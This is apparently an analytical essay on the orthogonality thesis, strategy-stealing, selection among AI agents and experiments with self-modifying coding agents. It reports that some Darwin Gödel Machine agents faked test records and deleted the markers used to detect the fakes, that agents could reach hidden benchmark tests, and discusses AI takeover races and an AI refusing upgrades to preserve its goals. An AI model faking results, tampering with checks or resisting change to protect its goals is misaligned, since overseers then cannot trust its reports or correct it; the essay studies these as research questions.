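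We can't use the slogan to work out which goals are tractable. Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that wants the SHA512 hash of the quantum state of the universe to be zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard function that turns any data into a string of 512 binary digits. Changing even one letter of the data changes the string unpredictably, so as far as anyone knows, the only way to get 512 zeros is to keep trying different inputs. Each input has about one chance in 10^154 of working. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, at one attempt per operation, would need about 10^96 years. Nor could anyone calculate the hash of the whole universe, because a full record of the universe would have to fit inside it.

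If aliens offered to pay us for zeros, we would not know how to start, and neither would an agent that wanted zeros for their own sake. The same is true of another of Yudkowsky's examples, making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. His thesis allows for such cases because it implies only that the agent would do no worse than people pursuing the same goal for money.

We know that paperclips can be made because factories make them every day. That evidence comes from metallurgy, and no fact about the nature of agents could replace it. Suppose the aliens instead paid us for each doubling of our own intelligence. We would have an enormous incentive and might still fail, as might an agent that wanted greater intelligence for its own sake. Yudkowsky's argument implies that a route open to the paid agent is also open to the unpaid one, but there may be no route, or it may lead to only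 a small gain.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's page objects that he discusses how hard goals are to achieve, not how hard they are to hold, and that perhaps no mind could want certain things and remain clever. Yudkowsky allows for this. He measures a goal's tractability only by how hard it is to find outward actions that achieve it. If an agent had special trouble continuing to want paperclips, or building a successor that wanted them, he would count that as evidence against the thesis, so he doesn't make the thesis true by definition.

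### What someone must believe to deny orthogonality

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong considers what denying orthogonality would imply. Someone who denies it must think that, for some goal G, no efficient agent with that goal can exist in the real world. It would follow that a being with unlimited intelligence and time that wanted G would fail if it tried to design an efficient agent with the same goal. A human society that spent a million years and huge resources on the project would also fail, and no training or evolutionary process could produce such an agent. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

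In a footnote, Armstrong gives the society an incentive. A powerful, truthful being promises great rewards if people design the agent and threatens to destroy everyone if they fail. The being also says that nobody will ever use the agent, so nobody has a moral reason to refuse. People therefore couldn't fail just because they didn't try. But if no design is possible, an incentive can't change that. Armstrong's list is persuasive when the goal is making paperclips because we already expect designers with a million years to succeed, and a large incentive adds little to that expectation.

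The list also commits the denier to thinking that a rich and highly motivated society could not achieve G itself. Armstrong says this runs counter to everything we know about human nature. He is right if G is making paperclips, but if G is getting zeros from the hash of the universe, the society could not achieve it, however motivated it was. So this part of his argument, like Yudkowsky's, applies only to tractable goals. Armstrong does say that an agent can have an impossible goal. An agent that wanted to disprove a basic law of logic, for example, would look for an inconsistency in classical logic, as mathematicians have occasionally done.

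He also describes ways to build capable agents with unusual goals. A person with a gun to his head may do almost anything the gunman wants without becoming less intelligent. A designer could recreate this arrangement in one machine by combining a simple program that measures progress towards G with a clever program whose only goal is to avoid punishment. The designer could also connect a modest AI whose goal is G to an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. The modest AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the best one for G.

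These designs make it hard to believe that only agents with a few particular goals can be very capable. But they may need more resources to run than a system that simply wants G, because the gunman has to keep checking on his victim. He can also enforce only goals he can measure.

### Existing, getting there and keeping up

The thought that every goal leaves the same routes open combines three claims:

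- *Existence*: some possible agent has this goal and this level of capability.
- *Reachability*: an actual agent, or the people building it, could get to that level from where they are now, with the goal intact.
- *Keeping Pace*: on the way there, the agent would not fall behind rivals that have other goals.

Yudkowsky and Armstrong make a strong case for Existence. One of Yudkowsky's arguments is that there are a great many possible minds. If we can describe a mind in a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim that none has a certain property has a great many chances to be false. A commenter replies that there are a great many whole numbers too, but none has two different prime factorizations. Yudkowsky accepts that the number of possible minds doesn't settle the matter alone. The same argument would imply that there are brilliant minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, but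 we might expect such minds to be weak or defective.

Instrumental convergence helps him tell the two cases apart. An agent that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will order the wrong amount of steel, but an agent that wants paperclips can get its sums right and has a reason to, because mistakes would leave it with fewer paperclips. So convergence supports Existence by answering the objection that an agent with a narrow goal must be ignorant of everything else.

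Convergence gives much less support to Reachability. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer does science because it can judge the value of science as well as we can. Bostrom says that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize their instrumental reasons. A beginner may therefore miss them. A child who cared only about paperclips might never learn to read, because she wouldn't know that reading leads to metallurgy. Ordinary children learn a lot before they know what it is for, partly because they enjoy it. The designers of an AI can avoid this problem by training it on many subjects first, but then its progress depends on their plans as well as its own reasons.

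Armstrong limits what he claims about Reachability. He says he will not try to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely in any "dynamical sense", and that his results do not prove the thesis for agents people could actually build. He describes two ways the thesis could fail for such agents. All the superintelligences that people could build might end up with one of a few goals, or there might just be large categories of goals that none of them could have. He considers the first very unlikely, because designers who expected their AI's goals to change would do all they could to prevent it. He admits that this argument is weaker against the second.

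An early draft of *General purpose intelligence* adds that the range of likely goals will narrow as people learn how AI gets built. Armstrong writes that, for practical purposes, the thesis "will likely have pretty much collapsed" on the eve of the first superintelligence. An AI could still have any goal in theory, but people would expect it to have either the goals its designers wanted or goals that resulted from particular mistakes.

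In Keeping Pace, convergence provides a motive, because an agent that would lose paperclips by falling behind has a reason to match its rivals. Whether it can match them depends on how much its goal handicaps it. In the comments on his page, Yudkowsky suggests that the thesis would be true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as efficient at thinking as any other agent with the same resources. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, in which the gap shrinks towards nothing as agents become more sophisticated. He thinks Yudkowsky's 99% confidence would be too high even if the standard were only 50% efficiency.

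Christiano doesn't think a gap of 5% would matter much. He imagines two projects racing to take over the world, with luck making the productivity of each vary by about a factor of two. The project with a 5% disadvantage would still have a 48% chance of being more productive. He notes that the disadvantage matters more if the luck averages out over time. For example, if the race had a hundred stages with independent luck in each, that project's chance of coming out ahead would be about 30%.

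The disadvantage also matters more if it slows growth. An agent that grows 5% more slowly than its rival will have doubled 19 times when the rival has doubled 20, so it will be half the rival's size. After the rival's hundredth doubling, the agent will be one thirty-second of the rival's size.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Mathematicians have proved that the second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could put a cross anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and use the strategy herself. Whenever the strategy required a square she had already taken, she could play somewhere else, because an extra cross never does any harm. Both players would then win, which is impossible. She can "steal" the strategy because both players have the same moves and the same aim.

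*The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) applies a similar idea to the long-run future. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one that doesn't want what people want) could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later what to use it for.

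Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI, and every group could do what the AI does. By symmetry, each of the hundred competitors can expect an equal share of the future, so people would end up with 99% of it on average. If this argument works, the AI's goal doesn't give it an advantage over people in gaining influence.

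Christiano presents the assumption as one made for the sake of argument, and it fails in several kinds of situation. The copier needs a similar starting position, since a strategy that starts with a billion dollars is no use to someone with ten dollars. The copier also has to understand the strategy. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, objects that people may be unable to understand, and therefore to copy, an AI's more subtle strategies.

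Christiano answers that people would have their own AI systems. They would tell such a system to gain influence they could use for whatever they wanted and to keep them in control, rather than to start a car company. The system would know as much as the unaligned AI about which resources are worth having. This is a good answer if people can build a system that capable and have it work for them, but an unaligned AI doesn't need to solve that problem to follow its own strategy.

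The tools also have to work equally well for both goals. A mine owner who wants more coal can weigh it at the end of each day. A charity that wants people to have good lives has no measure that simple, so it will find it harder to train an AI for the job or to tell whether its staff are succeeding.

The argument also requires that one competitor's gain be the other's loss, as in noughts and crosses. Otherwise, a competitor's goals can affect which threats are believable. Suppose two farmers share a dam. One demands three-quarters of the water and threatens to burst the dam if he gets less, because he would rather lose it than give way. The other can't make the same threat believably, because he knows she would never flood the valley.

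People might also not try to gain influence. Christiano accepts that those who care less about the distant future will have less influence over it, but he thinks this gives unaligned AIs only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai replies that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the future's potential value. Christiano also worries that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

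### An agent that wants to be stupid

Bostrom made an exception to orthogonality for a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid. Suppose someone offers such a machine a chip that would double its abilities. It could install the chip as easily as any other machine, but it chooses not to. In the terms used for Ines and Tomas, Goal Pursuit is false but Route Exists is true. The exception therefore shows that the machine's goal limits how capable it will become, but not that the goal limits how capable it could become.

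Armstrong leaves such goals out of his version of the thesis. He excludes any goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. He also excludes goals that are too complicated to use. For example, an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal is would achieve little. He adds that it is hard to see how an agent that wanted to be less efficient could have become intelligent, which is a doubt about Reachability.

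Lincoln Cannon thinks that exceptions like these weaken the orthogonality thesis more than Bostrom acknowledges. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), he notes that Bostrom called the constraints "weak" in 2012 but dropped the word when he revised the passage for *Superintelligence*. Cannon argues that countless goals are too complicated for a small mind to hold, and that countless others undermine themselves and so cannot last. He concludes that, strictly speaking, these qualifications defeat the thesis.

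Cannon would be right if the thesis were that every combination of intelligence and goals is possible, but Bostrom says only that "more or less" any combination is. Counting the excluded goals doesn't help Cannon's case much either. Infinitely many goals are too complicated for a pocket calculator, but a more capable machine can hold more of them, so this constraint weakens as capability rises. Cannon agrees that intelligent agents could have a much wider range of goals than our experience of people and animals suggests.

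Yudkowsky allows a further exception that may matter more. His thesis covers goals that concern results, such as the number of paperclips, and leave the agent free to choose its methods. Many human values concern methods. A doctor may want to cure a disease without experimenting on anyone against their will. If she thinks like the paid paperclip makers, she will find the same plans as a doctor without that scruple but not be willing to carry out all of them.

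### Beliefs and values that change together

The alien example works because we can change what people want to make without changing what they know. Jessica Taylor doubts that values and knowledge separate so neatly in real agents. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay that builds on her view, describes her "obliqueness thesis" as the claim that some of an agent's values change as it learns. On this view, agents don't have one part for beliefs, which improves with intelligence, and a separate part for values, which stays the same.

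This can happen because we describe what we want in terms of what we believe about the world. A chemist in 1750 might have wanted to collect as much phlogiston as possible, since people then thought burning things gave off a substance by that name. Once he learned that phlogiston did not exist, he could not have kept pursuing that goal as before. Paperclips exist, but a commenter on Yudkowsky's page wonders what a paperclip maximizer would do when it learned that static electricity can hold papers together. It might have to decide whether a charged sheet of plastic is a paperclip.

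Taylor doesn't claim that all intelligent agents will come to want the same thing, and her view allows for very capable agents with very strange goals. But it counts against the strong form of orthogonality, because some goals may fit more easily than others with an accurate picture of the world. A defender can reply that an agent could choose a precise definition early, for example by specifying the shape and material of a paperclip, and keep it whatever else it learned, though this is easier for paperclips than for kindness.

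Even if an agent's values change as it learns, it may become just as capable as it would have been otherwise. A chemist who gives up on phlogiston may lose a goal that depended on it and still become a better chemist. Learning would limit his skill only if he foresaw the change in his goal and stopped studying to prevent it.

Wei Dai suggested a more direct connection in his comments on the draft of *General purpose intelligence*. Perhaps an agent can't improve itself beyond a certain point without being good at philosophy, and perhaps any agent good enough at philosophy settles on one particular goal. Then every agent above that point would have the same goal, and an agent determined to keep a different goal couldn't improve past it.

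Armstrong answered that this is an extraordinary claim, and that it would sound much less plausible with "mathematical ability" in place of "philosophical ability". Wei Dai replied that the two abilities differ, because an agent that works out better methods of making decisions is asking how it ought to choose, which is close to asking what it ought to want. Philosophers also dislike arbitrary answers, and might come to find most goals arbitrary.

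Another commenter pointed out that an agent with a definite goal has no reason to replace it just because it is arbitrary, since it would then achieve less of what it wants now. The agent can still adopt a better way of making decisions if that helps it reach its goal. This seems right for such an agent, but Wei Dai thinks that people do not have definite goals, and that evolution may rarely produce creatures that do. If so, an agent might have to do some philosophy before it had a definite goal to protect.

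### What generality costs

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge objects on engineering grounds to orthogonality at runtime, the idea that a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while it is running. He distinguishes this from orthogonality in design, the idea that someone could build an AI for any goal.

An AI that could switch freely between goals would have three separate parts: a world model to predict what each action leads to, a reward function to score the predictions, and a planner to pick the best action. To change the goal, an engineer would replace only the reward function. But planning every action from scratch takes a lot of computing, so engineers often train a system to go straight from a situation to an action. This takes much less computing when the system runs, but what the system has learned for one goal may be useless for another.

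A delivery robot could plan each trip from a map, using 100 units of computing each time. Or it could use 1,000 units to learn one route and then 1 unit for each trip. From the eleventh trip on, learning the route uses less computing in total, and after a thousand trips the robot has used about 2,000 units instead of 100,000. But if it gets a new destination every five trips, learning each route and making the trips takes 1,005 units, while planning them takes only 500. Millidge concludes that full generality requires too much computing to expect by default, and that different systems will balance flexibility and computing use differently.

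Commenters reply that orthogonality is a claim about which agents are possible, not about how engineers will build them. Specialization also doesn't obviously favor any particular goal, since a machine that makes paperclips benefits about as much from specializing as one that makes staples.

Still, Millidge's point that a specialized system may learn only what helps with its current goal is relevant to Reachability. A program that has learned only chess has learned nothing about designing chips, so it may be further from improving its own hardware than a program whose work required some physics. This difference comes from the work each program was trained to do, and experiments can measure it.

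Training on very broad data may make the difference smaller. Another commenter on Millidge's post observes that large models trained this way are already good at pursuing almost any goal a person might plausibly have. This flexibility may not extend to goals that no person would have.

### Selection among competing agents

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't make an agent kind. It disputes the assumption that agents with such goals would survive training, self-modification and competition. It argues that agents do better in the long run if they value intelligence and open options for their own sake, and that competition will favour these agents for the same reason that evolution favours useful traits.

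The essay's main reason is that keeping a narrow goal uses up resources. As a paperclip maximizer's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It also has to reject changes to its own motives that would make it more competitive. A rival that simply wants to be more intelligent would not use resources this way and would gradually get ahead.

The essay mentions the standard reply that a paperclip maximizer can do science and build computers now and make paperclips later. It grants that an agent doesn't have to value intelligence for its own sake to use it. But it maintains that the real test is whether the agent's motives survive repeated competition and changes in its understanding of the world.

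The strength of this argument depends on whether the computing needed to keep a goal grows with the agent. Suppose a paperclip maximizer spends 10 units of computing on keeping its definition up to date. That is a tenth of its resources if it has 100 units, but only a hundred-thousandth if it has a million, so a fixed amount soon stops mattering. If every part of the agent has to spend 5% of its effort on keeping the goal, that share never shrinks, and with each doubling the agent falls further behind agents without this overhead. The essay doesn't estimate how much computing is needed or show whether the amount would stay fixed or grow with the agent.

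In his comments on Yudkowsky's page, Christiano had suggested how pursuing a goal might use up a proportion of an agent's resources. A powerful agent may contain many processes, some of which are better at spreading themselves than at serving its goal, and keeping them in check might take constant effort. An agent that wanted only to expand its own influence could let them spread and save the effort. Christiano thinks human values are more likely than paperclips to be disadvantaged in this way, so he would regard most plausible failures of orthogonality as bad news.

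An agent that wants more intelligence may still have a problem with definitions, because it has to decide what counts as intelligence and whether a successor that scores higher on some measure really has more of it. People have found it much harder to agree on a definition of intelligence than of a paperclip.

Competition also doesn't always reward intelligence. A commenter on the 2026 essay points out that ants are hugely successful because they suit their surroundings. If software can copy itself using very few resources, large numbers of simple and varied agents might defeat a few very clever ones. The author replies that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. That answers the point about ants, but it is less reassuring about software that could change as quickly as its opponents.

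Finally, selection takes time and requires rivals. If a paperclip maximizer got far enough ahead, it could prevent anyone else from competing, and a 5% disadvantage would no longer matter. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this possibility "the real crux". It replies that even an agent without rivals would need intelligence to watch for new ones, repair itself and control its descendants. But the essay itself says that an agent can use intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer would have a good reason to do all this, because a new rival might use steel for something other than paperclips.

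## Experiments in which the task decides whether a system improves

Some AI agents can now rewrite their own code, so researchers can test whether the tasks an agent practises on affect how well it improves itself. In one set of experiments, a method that had doubled an agent's score on programming tasks usually did not improve its score when the tasks were reviewing papers and training robots.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

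The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a hypothetical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, rely on tests instead. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The system then repeats four steps:

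1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent looks at records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a programming test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

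The language model stays the same, and only the scaffold around it changes. One change let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of the whole file. Another made it try each problem several times and pick the best attempt.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, another run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

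The archive seems to have mattered a great deal, because two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. *Darwin Godel Machine*, a reader's summary on Hugging Face, gives the SWE-bench scores of two simpler versions. One always built on the latest agent and reached only 23.0%, while the other had the first agent write all the changes and reached 39.0%. So the first agent could find 19 of the 30 percentage points gained without getting any better at finding improvements. The other 11 apparently came from letting improved agents write the changes.

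Zhang and colleagues say their method relies on the assumption that an agent with a better coding score is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible because changing an agent's code is a programming task. An agent that practises coding is also practising the work its research requires, so its research output should rise quickly with its capability (a high λ in the growth model). If the agent practised poetry, it might write better poems without any effect on its research.

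The choice of practice task mattered even within programming. The agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that had developed on Polyglot. But the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, barely above the starting point. SWE-bench problems often require changes to several files, while Polyglot problems mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so an agent may learn more from SWE-bench. Each comparison rests on a single agent, though.

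A good score is also an imperfect sign that an agent will have good successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants.

### Reviewing papers and training robots

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the Darwin Gödel Machine on two tasks other than rewriting an agent's code. In the first, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the second, it writes a reward function for a simulated four-legged robot, which then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agents practised by writing reward functions for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write one that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible.

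The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses its next improvement using a prompt that its designers wrote for coding and that it cannot edit. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompt by hand to suit the new tasks. They also built a new kind of system called a hyperagent, which is a single program with two parts. Its task agent does the task, and its meta agent rewrites the whole program, including itself, so a hyperagent can change how it looks for improvements. The meta agent starts with only a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

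The researchers kept the language models, the tests and the number of rounds fixed, along with the rule for choosing parents. That rule gives each agent in the archive a weight of

1/(1 + e^(−10(*s* − *m*))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *s* is the agent's score, *m* is the average score of the three best agents, and *n* is the number of working offspring it already has. Suppose *m* is 0.40. An agent that scores 0.40 and has three offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125. An agent that scores only 0.20 but has no offspring gets 0.119, so it is almost as likely to become a parent.

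Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and tested the best agents on tasks they had held back. The table gives the median score, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
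| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

With only five runs, each interval extends roughly from the worst run to the best. So at least one run of the original system reached about 0.5 on paper review, though most achieved nothing.

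The hyperagents scored significantly higher than the original system and both of their simplified versions. Their lead over the hand-customised system was not significant on either task. Five runs are too few to detect a modest difference reliably, so the two may be equally good or the hyperagents may be somewhat better.

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review overstates how much better the hyperagents became at judging papers. The first agent scored 0.0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the early progress came from fixing this. Accuracy figures in one hyperagent's notes imply that conferences had accepted about half of the papers it practised on. If the same was true of the final test, an agent that fixed the format and then guessed at random would score about 0.5. The hyperagents' 0.710 is still an improvement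 of about 0.2 on that.

On the full Polyglot test, the hyperagents' score rose from 0.084 to 0.267 (0.231–0.280), and the original system's from 0.142 to 0.307. The gains are similar, even though nobody had designed the hyperagents' improvement procedure for coding. But according to *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), agents in both systems could have reached Polyglot's hidden tests. The Hyperagents researchers confirmed the flaw in their set-up, but whether it affected the published scores is unclear.

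### Taking an improvement procedure to a new subject

If hyperagents learn how to improve and not just how to review papers, that skill should help them with other subjects. Zhang and colleagues tested this on grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. An agent gives each solution one of four marks, and its score is how often it agrees with human experts.

One experiment took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards, and transferred the task agent, the meta agent, both or neither, using the original version of any agent that was not transferred. The meta agent was then kept unchanged while it produced new task agents for 50 rounds.

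| Transferred part | Median improvement in grading score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, brought no improvement when the researchers transferred them (0.0, interval 0.0–0.010). Its hand-written prompt had helped with papers and robots, but the system had not learned how to improve in a way that worked elsewhere.

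Some of what the hyperagents had learned would be useful in any subject. They kept a record of which changes had raised their scores, and they wrote notes for later versions. One hyperagent noted that a recent change had gone too far, with the reviewer now accepting 94% of papers, and then tightened the criteria for rejection.

The grading scores also started at 0.0 because of a formatting failure, so part of the gain of 0.620 came from learning to format answers. Even so, in four of the five runs with the original meta agent and task agent, the score rose by 0.01 or less over fifty rounds, so the original meta agent usually could not fix even this simple formatting problem.

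With more time and a meta agent that could keep changing, hyperagents that started from scratch did almost as well as transferred ones. After 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and the new ones reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680), which is not a significant difference. Earlier practice seems to have made progress faster, but we have no good evidence that it let the hyperagents get further.

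In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Hyperagents and two other methods on six computer games, again without changing the language models. Agents improved on new levels of the game they had practised in 16 of the 18 combinations of method and game. Practising one game could help or harm performance at another. With all three methods, agents that practised Hero got better at Sweepmine, but agents that practised Sweepmine got slightly worse at Hero.

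Practising Hero lowered Hyperagents' score on new levels of Hero from 0.100 to 0.085 but raised its score on Sweepmine from 0.086 to 0.264. Practising Sweepmine itself raised the Sweepmine score only to 0.205. So the best task to practise is not always the one being tested, and it may be hard to predict.

The choice of levels also mattered. In a game called Combat, Hyperagents scored 1.433 on new levels of medium difficulty after practising varied levels of the same difficulty, but 0.772 after practising a single level repeatedly.

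Xu and colleagues also checked which changes the agents kept. In the main experiments, none affected the improvement procedure, although Hyperagents was free to rewrite it. In later variants that explicitly allowed such changes, they made up 20% to 45% of the total. One of these variants scored 1.326 on Combat, compared with 1.207 for a version whose improvement procedure could not change. So an agent may have a way to become better at improving itself and not use it.

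### Rewarding the win or the steps towards it

Jessica Taylor, who proposed the obliqueness thesis, argues that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is not neutral between goals, because some reward functions produce more capable agents than others. Her example is the game Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps to beat, such as exploring, gathering materials and making equipment. Taylor says that rewarding an AI only when it wins fails in practice, and that the AI is much more likely to win if we reward it for exploring and finding new resources.

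An agent rewarded only for winning may learn nothing because it almost never wins. Suppose a game has ten stages, and an untrained agent has one chance in ten of getting through each. It will win about once in ten billion games. If each stage has its own reward, the agent will receive its first reward after about ten games. Once it has mastered the first stage, it can reach the second in every game and start learning that.

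Taylor cites no experiment on Minecraft, but the robots in Hyperagents show something similar. When the reward is the height of the robot's torso, the robot learns to stand still, as tall as it can. Jumping would raise its torso higher, but it would have to crouch first, and crouching loses reward. The hyperagents almost always wrote less direct rewards that led the robot to jump. The hand-customised systems often got no further than a robot that stood tall, and their median score of 0.348 is the same as the direct reward's.

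Training on exactly what we want can work worse than training on something else, but for different reasons in these two cases. An agent rewarded for winning Minecraft gets the reward too rarely to learn from it. A robot rewarded for torso height gets the reward all the time, but the reward leads it away from the better strategy.

Taylor suggests that evolution may have produced the same solution. People generally want more immediate things that used to lead to descendants, rather than as many descendants as possible, perhaps because such desires are easier for brains to act on. She accepts that some other kind of agent might pursue any goal equally well, but thinks this matters little if nobody builds such agents.

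Her argument shows that the choice of reward can affect how capable a trained agent becomes, but not that wanting to win Minecraft makes an agent worse at the game. A person who wants only to win can work out that she needs iron and go looking for it. The untrained agent in the example can't, because it has no plan and only repeats what has brought it rewards before.

### Answers that a program can check

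Training also depends on whether a computer can tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a language model solves a certain kind of problem correctly one time in ten. In twenty attempts, it has an 88% chance of getting at least one right. A reliable checker can pick out the correct attempts for developers to train the model on. Without a checker, any correct attempts stay mixed in with a larger number of wrong ones.

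An unreliable checker may not help much. Suppose 10 out of 100 attempts are right, and the checker accepts all 10 but also accepts one in five of the wrong ones. The training material then contains 10 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so only about 36% of it is correct. If the checker accepted only one wrong answer in a hundred, about 92% would be correct.

This fits the pattern in Chen and colleagues' survey. Training on self-generated material works for code and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and gets worse results on tasks that programs cannot check. The survey ranks methods of checking from formal proof checkers, the most reliable, down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work. Researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement with more reliable checks. But most of the papers in the survey are months old, and they study different systems and tasks, so this comparison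 is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

Studies of how models revise their own answers also suggest that improvement depends on the task. Chen and colleagues describe an influential finding that, without outside feedback, language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision mainly improved style, fluency and terminology, and did less to make the translations faithful to the original. A model can presumably detect a clumsy sentence more easily than its own misunderstanding of the source.

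A task can be scored even if it has no objectively correct answers. Zhang and colleagues chose paper review because reviewers disagree and there is no objective truth to check against. The hyperagents still improved, because the researchers had a list of actual decisions and could count how many predictions matched. The agents learned to predict those decisions, but the experiment did not test whether they could write useful reviews, which would be much harder to score.

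A system that can edit its own code may also interfere with the check. Sakana AI, which helped develop a system of this kind, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that its agents sometimes faked records of software tests they had never run. An agent could later mistake its fake record for a real one and conclude that its code had passed. The researchers then asked the system to fix the problem and scored its attempts. It often found real solutions, but in some cases it deleted the markers that the scoring program used to detect fake records, and one agent that did this got a perfect score.

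### The task or the improvement procedure

One explanation of these results is that the objective, meaning whatever training or testing rewards, determines what a system can learn. This would be why an agent gets better at improving itself when it practises coding but not when it practises paper review. The other explanation is that only a badly designed improvement procedure depends so heavily on the objective, and that a good one would work for almost any task.

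The second explanation fits the failure of the original Darwin Gödel Machine better. The customised version used the same papers, robots and language models but a different prompt for proposing improvements, and the median on paper review rose from 0.0 to 0.590. Hyperagents did at least as well without a prompt designed for the subject. Improvement on paper review was therefore possible, and the original system failed because it looked for improvements in the wrong way.

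But a better procedure still needs feedback. The hyperagents had a hundred practice papers with known decisions and a simulator that measured the robot's speed. No improvement procedure could have learned to predict decisions without seeing some real ones, just as the model that practised on its own imaginary coin tosses could not learn that the coin was fair. Useful feedback is plentiful for some objectives and scarce for others, so the first explanation is still partly right.

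Nobody has yet run the experiment that would best separate the two. It would have identical hyperagents each practise a different subject, then measure how well they improve themselves at a task new to all of them. In the grading test, every transferred hyperagent had practised both paper review and robot rewards, so we don't know whether practising another subject would have made them better or worse at improving themselves. Xu and colleagues compared different practice games, but they measured how well the agents played afterwards, not how well they could improve themselves.

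All these experiments also used fixed language models. The agents could reorganise how they used a model but could not train a better one. An objective that has little effect on how an agent changes its scaffold could have a large effect on an agent that retrains its own model, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unlimited or accelerating improvement.

### What an agent practises and what it wants

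The researchers chose what each of these systems practised, and the selection rule favoured agents with high scores. A high score on SWE-bench was the objective of the process, but this doesn't mean that any of the agents wanted a high score, let alone that they wanted nothing else.

An agent that deliberates about how to improve can practise one thing to achieve another. Zhang and colleagues remark that getting better at poetry would not necessarily make an agent better at modifying its own code. An agent that knew this, and whose final goal was to write great poems, could spend a year on programming problems, use what it learned to improve itself, and then go back to poetry. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer similarly studies electromagnetism to make more paperclips.

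The hyperagents already did something like this for the robot. The researchers asked for a high torso, and the agents wrote rewards for other behaviour because it would lead to a jump. Likewise, an agent that wanted only to win Minecraft could train a successor by rewarding it for finding iron. The agent could then use Taylor's argument to choose the reward, and the argument would not count against its goal. But the successor might end up caring about iron instead of winning, so the agent would also have to think about goal preservation.

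So the failure of a system trained on paper review is weak evidence about an agent whose final goal is to review papers well. Such an agent would fail in the same way only if it could practise nothing else, or if it didn't realize that other practice would help. Both are possible. The original hyperagents could edit any part of their code, but with their first meta agent they still usually failed to correct the format of their answers. An agent may need considerable skill before it can see which other practice would help.

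The final goal may also matter again when the agent goes back to pursuing it after working on its capabilities. The poet could use automatic tests to check that its new code runs and that it solves programming problems faster. But to find out whether its poems had improved, it would have to trust its own taste or ask readers, whereas a paperclip maximizer could count paperclips.

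## Costs of an upgrade that depend on the agent's values

The poet that spent a year on programming so that it could improve itself risked becoming an excellent programmer that no longer cared about poetry and wrote no poems. An agent can therefore have a way to become more capable and still be right, given what it wants, not to use it. The agent might lose its goal, have to do something it refuses to do, or turn others against it. If these drawbacks are greater for some goals than for others, an agent's final goal can affect how capable it becomes, even if all agents have the same laboratory.

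### Why an AI might refuse to build a better one

Yudkowsky imagines that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, just as Omohundro's chess robot would avoid a change that altered its goal. Salib thinks an AI should be equally wary of building a more capable successor, because the successor may have different goals and will be better at achieving them. People fear building AI more capable than themselves for the same reasons.

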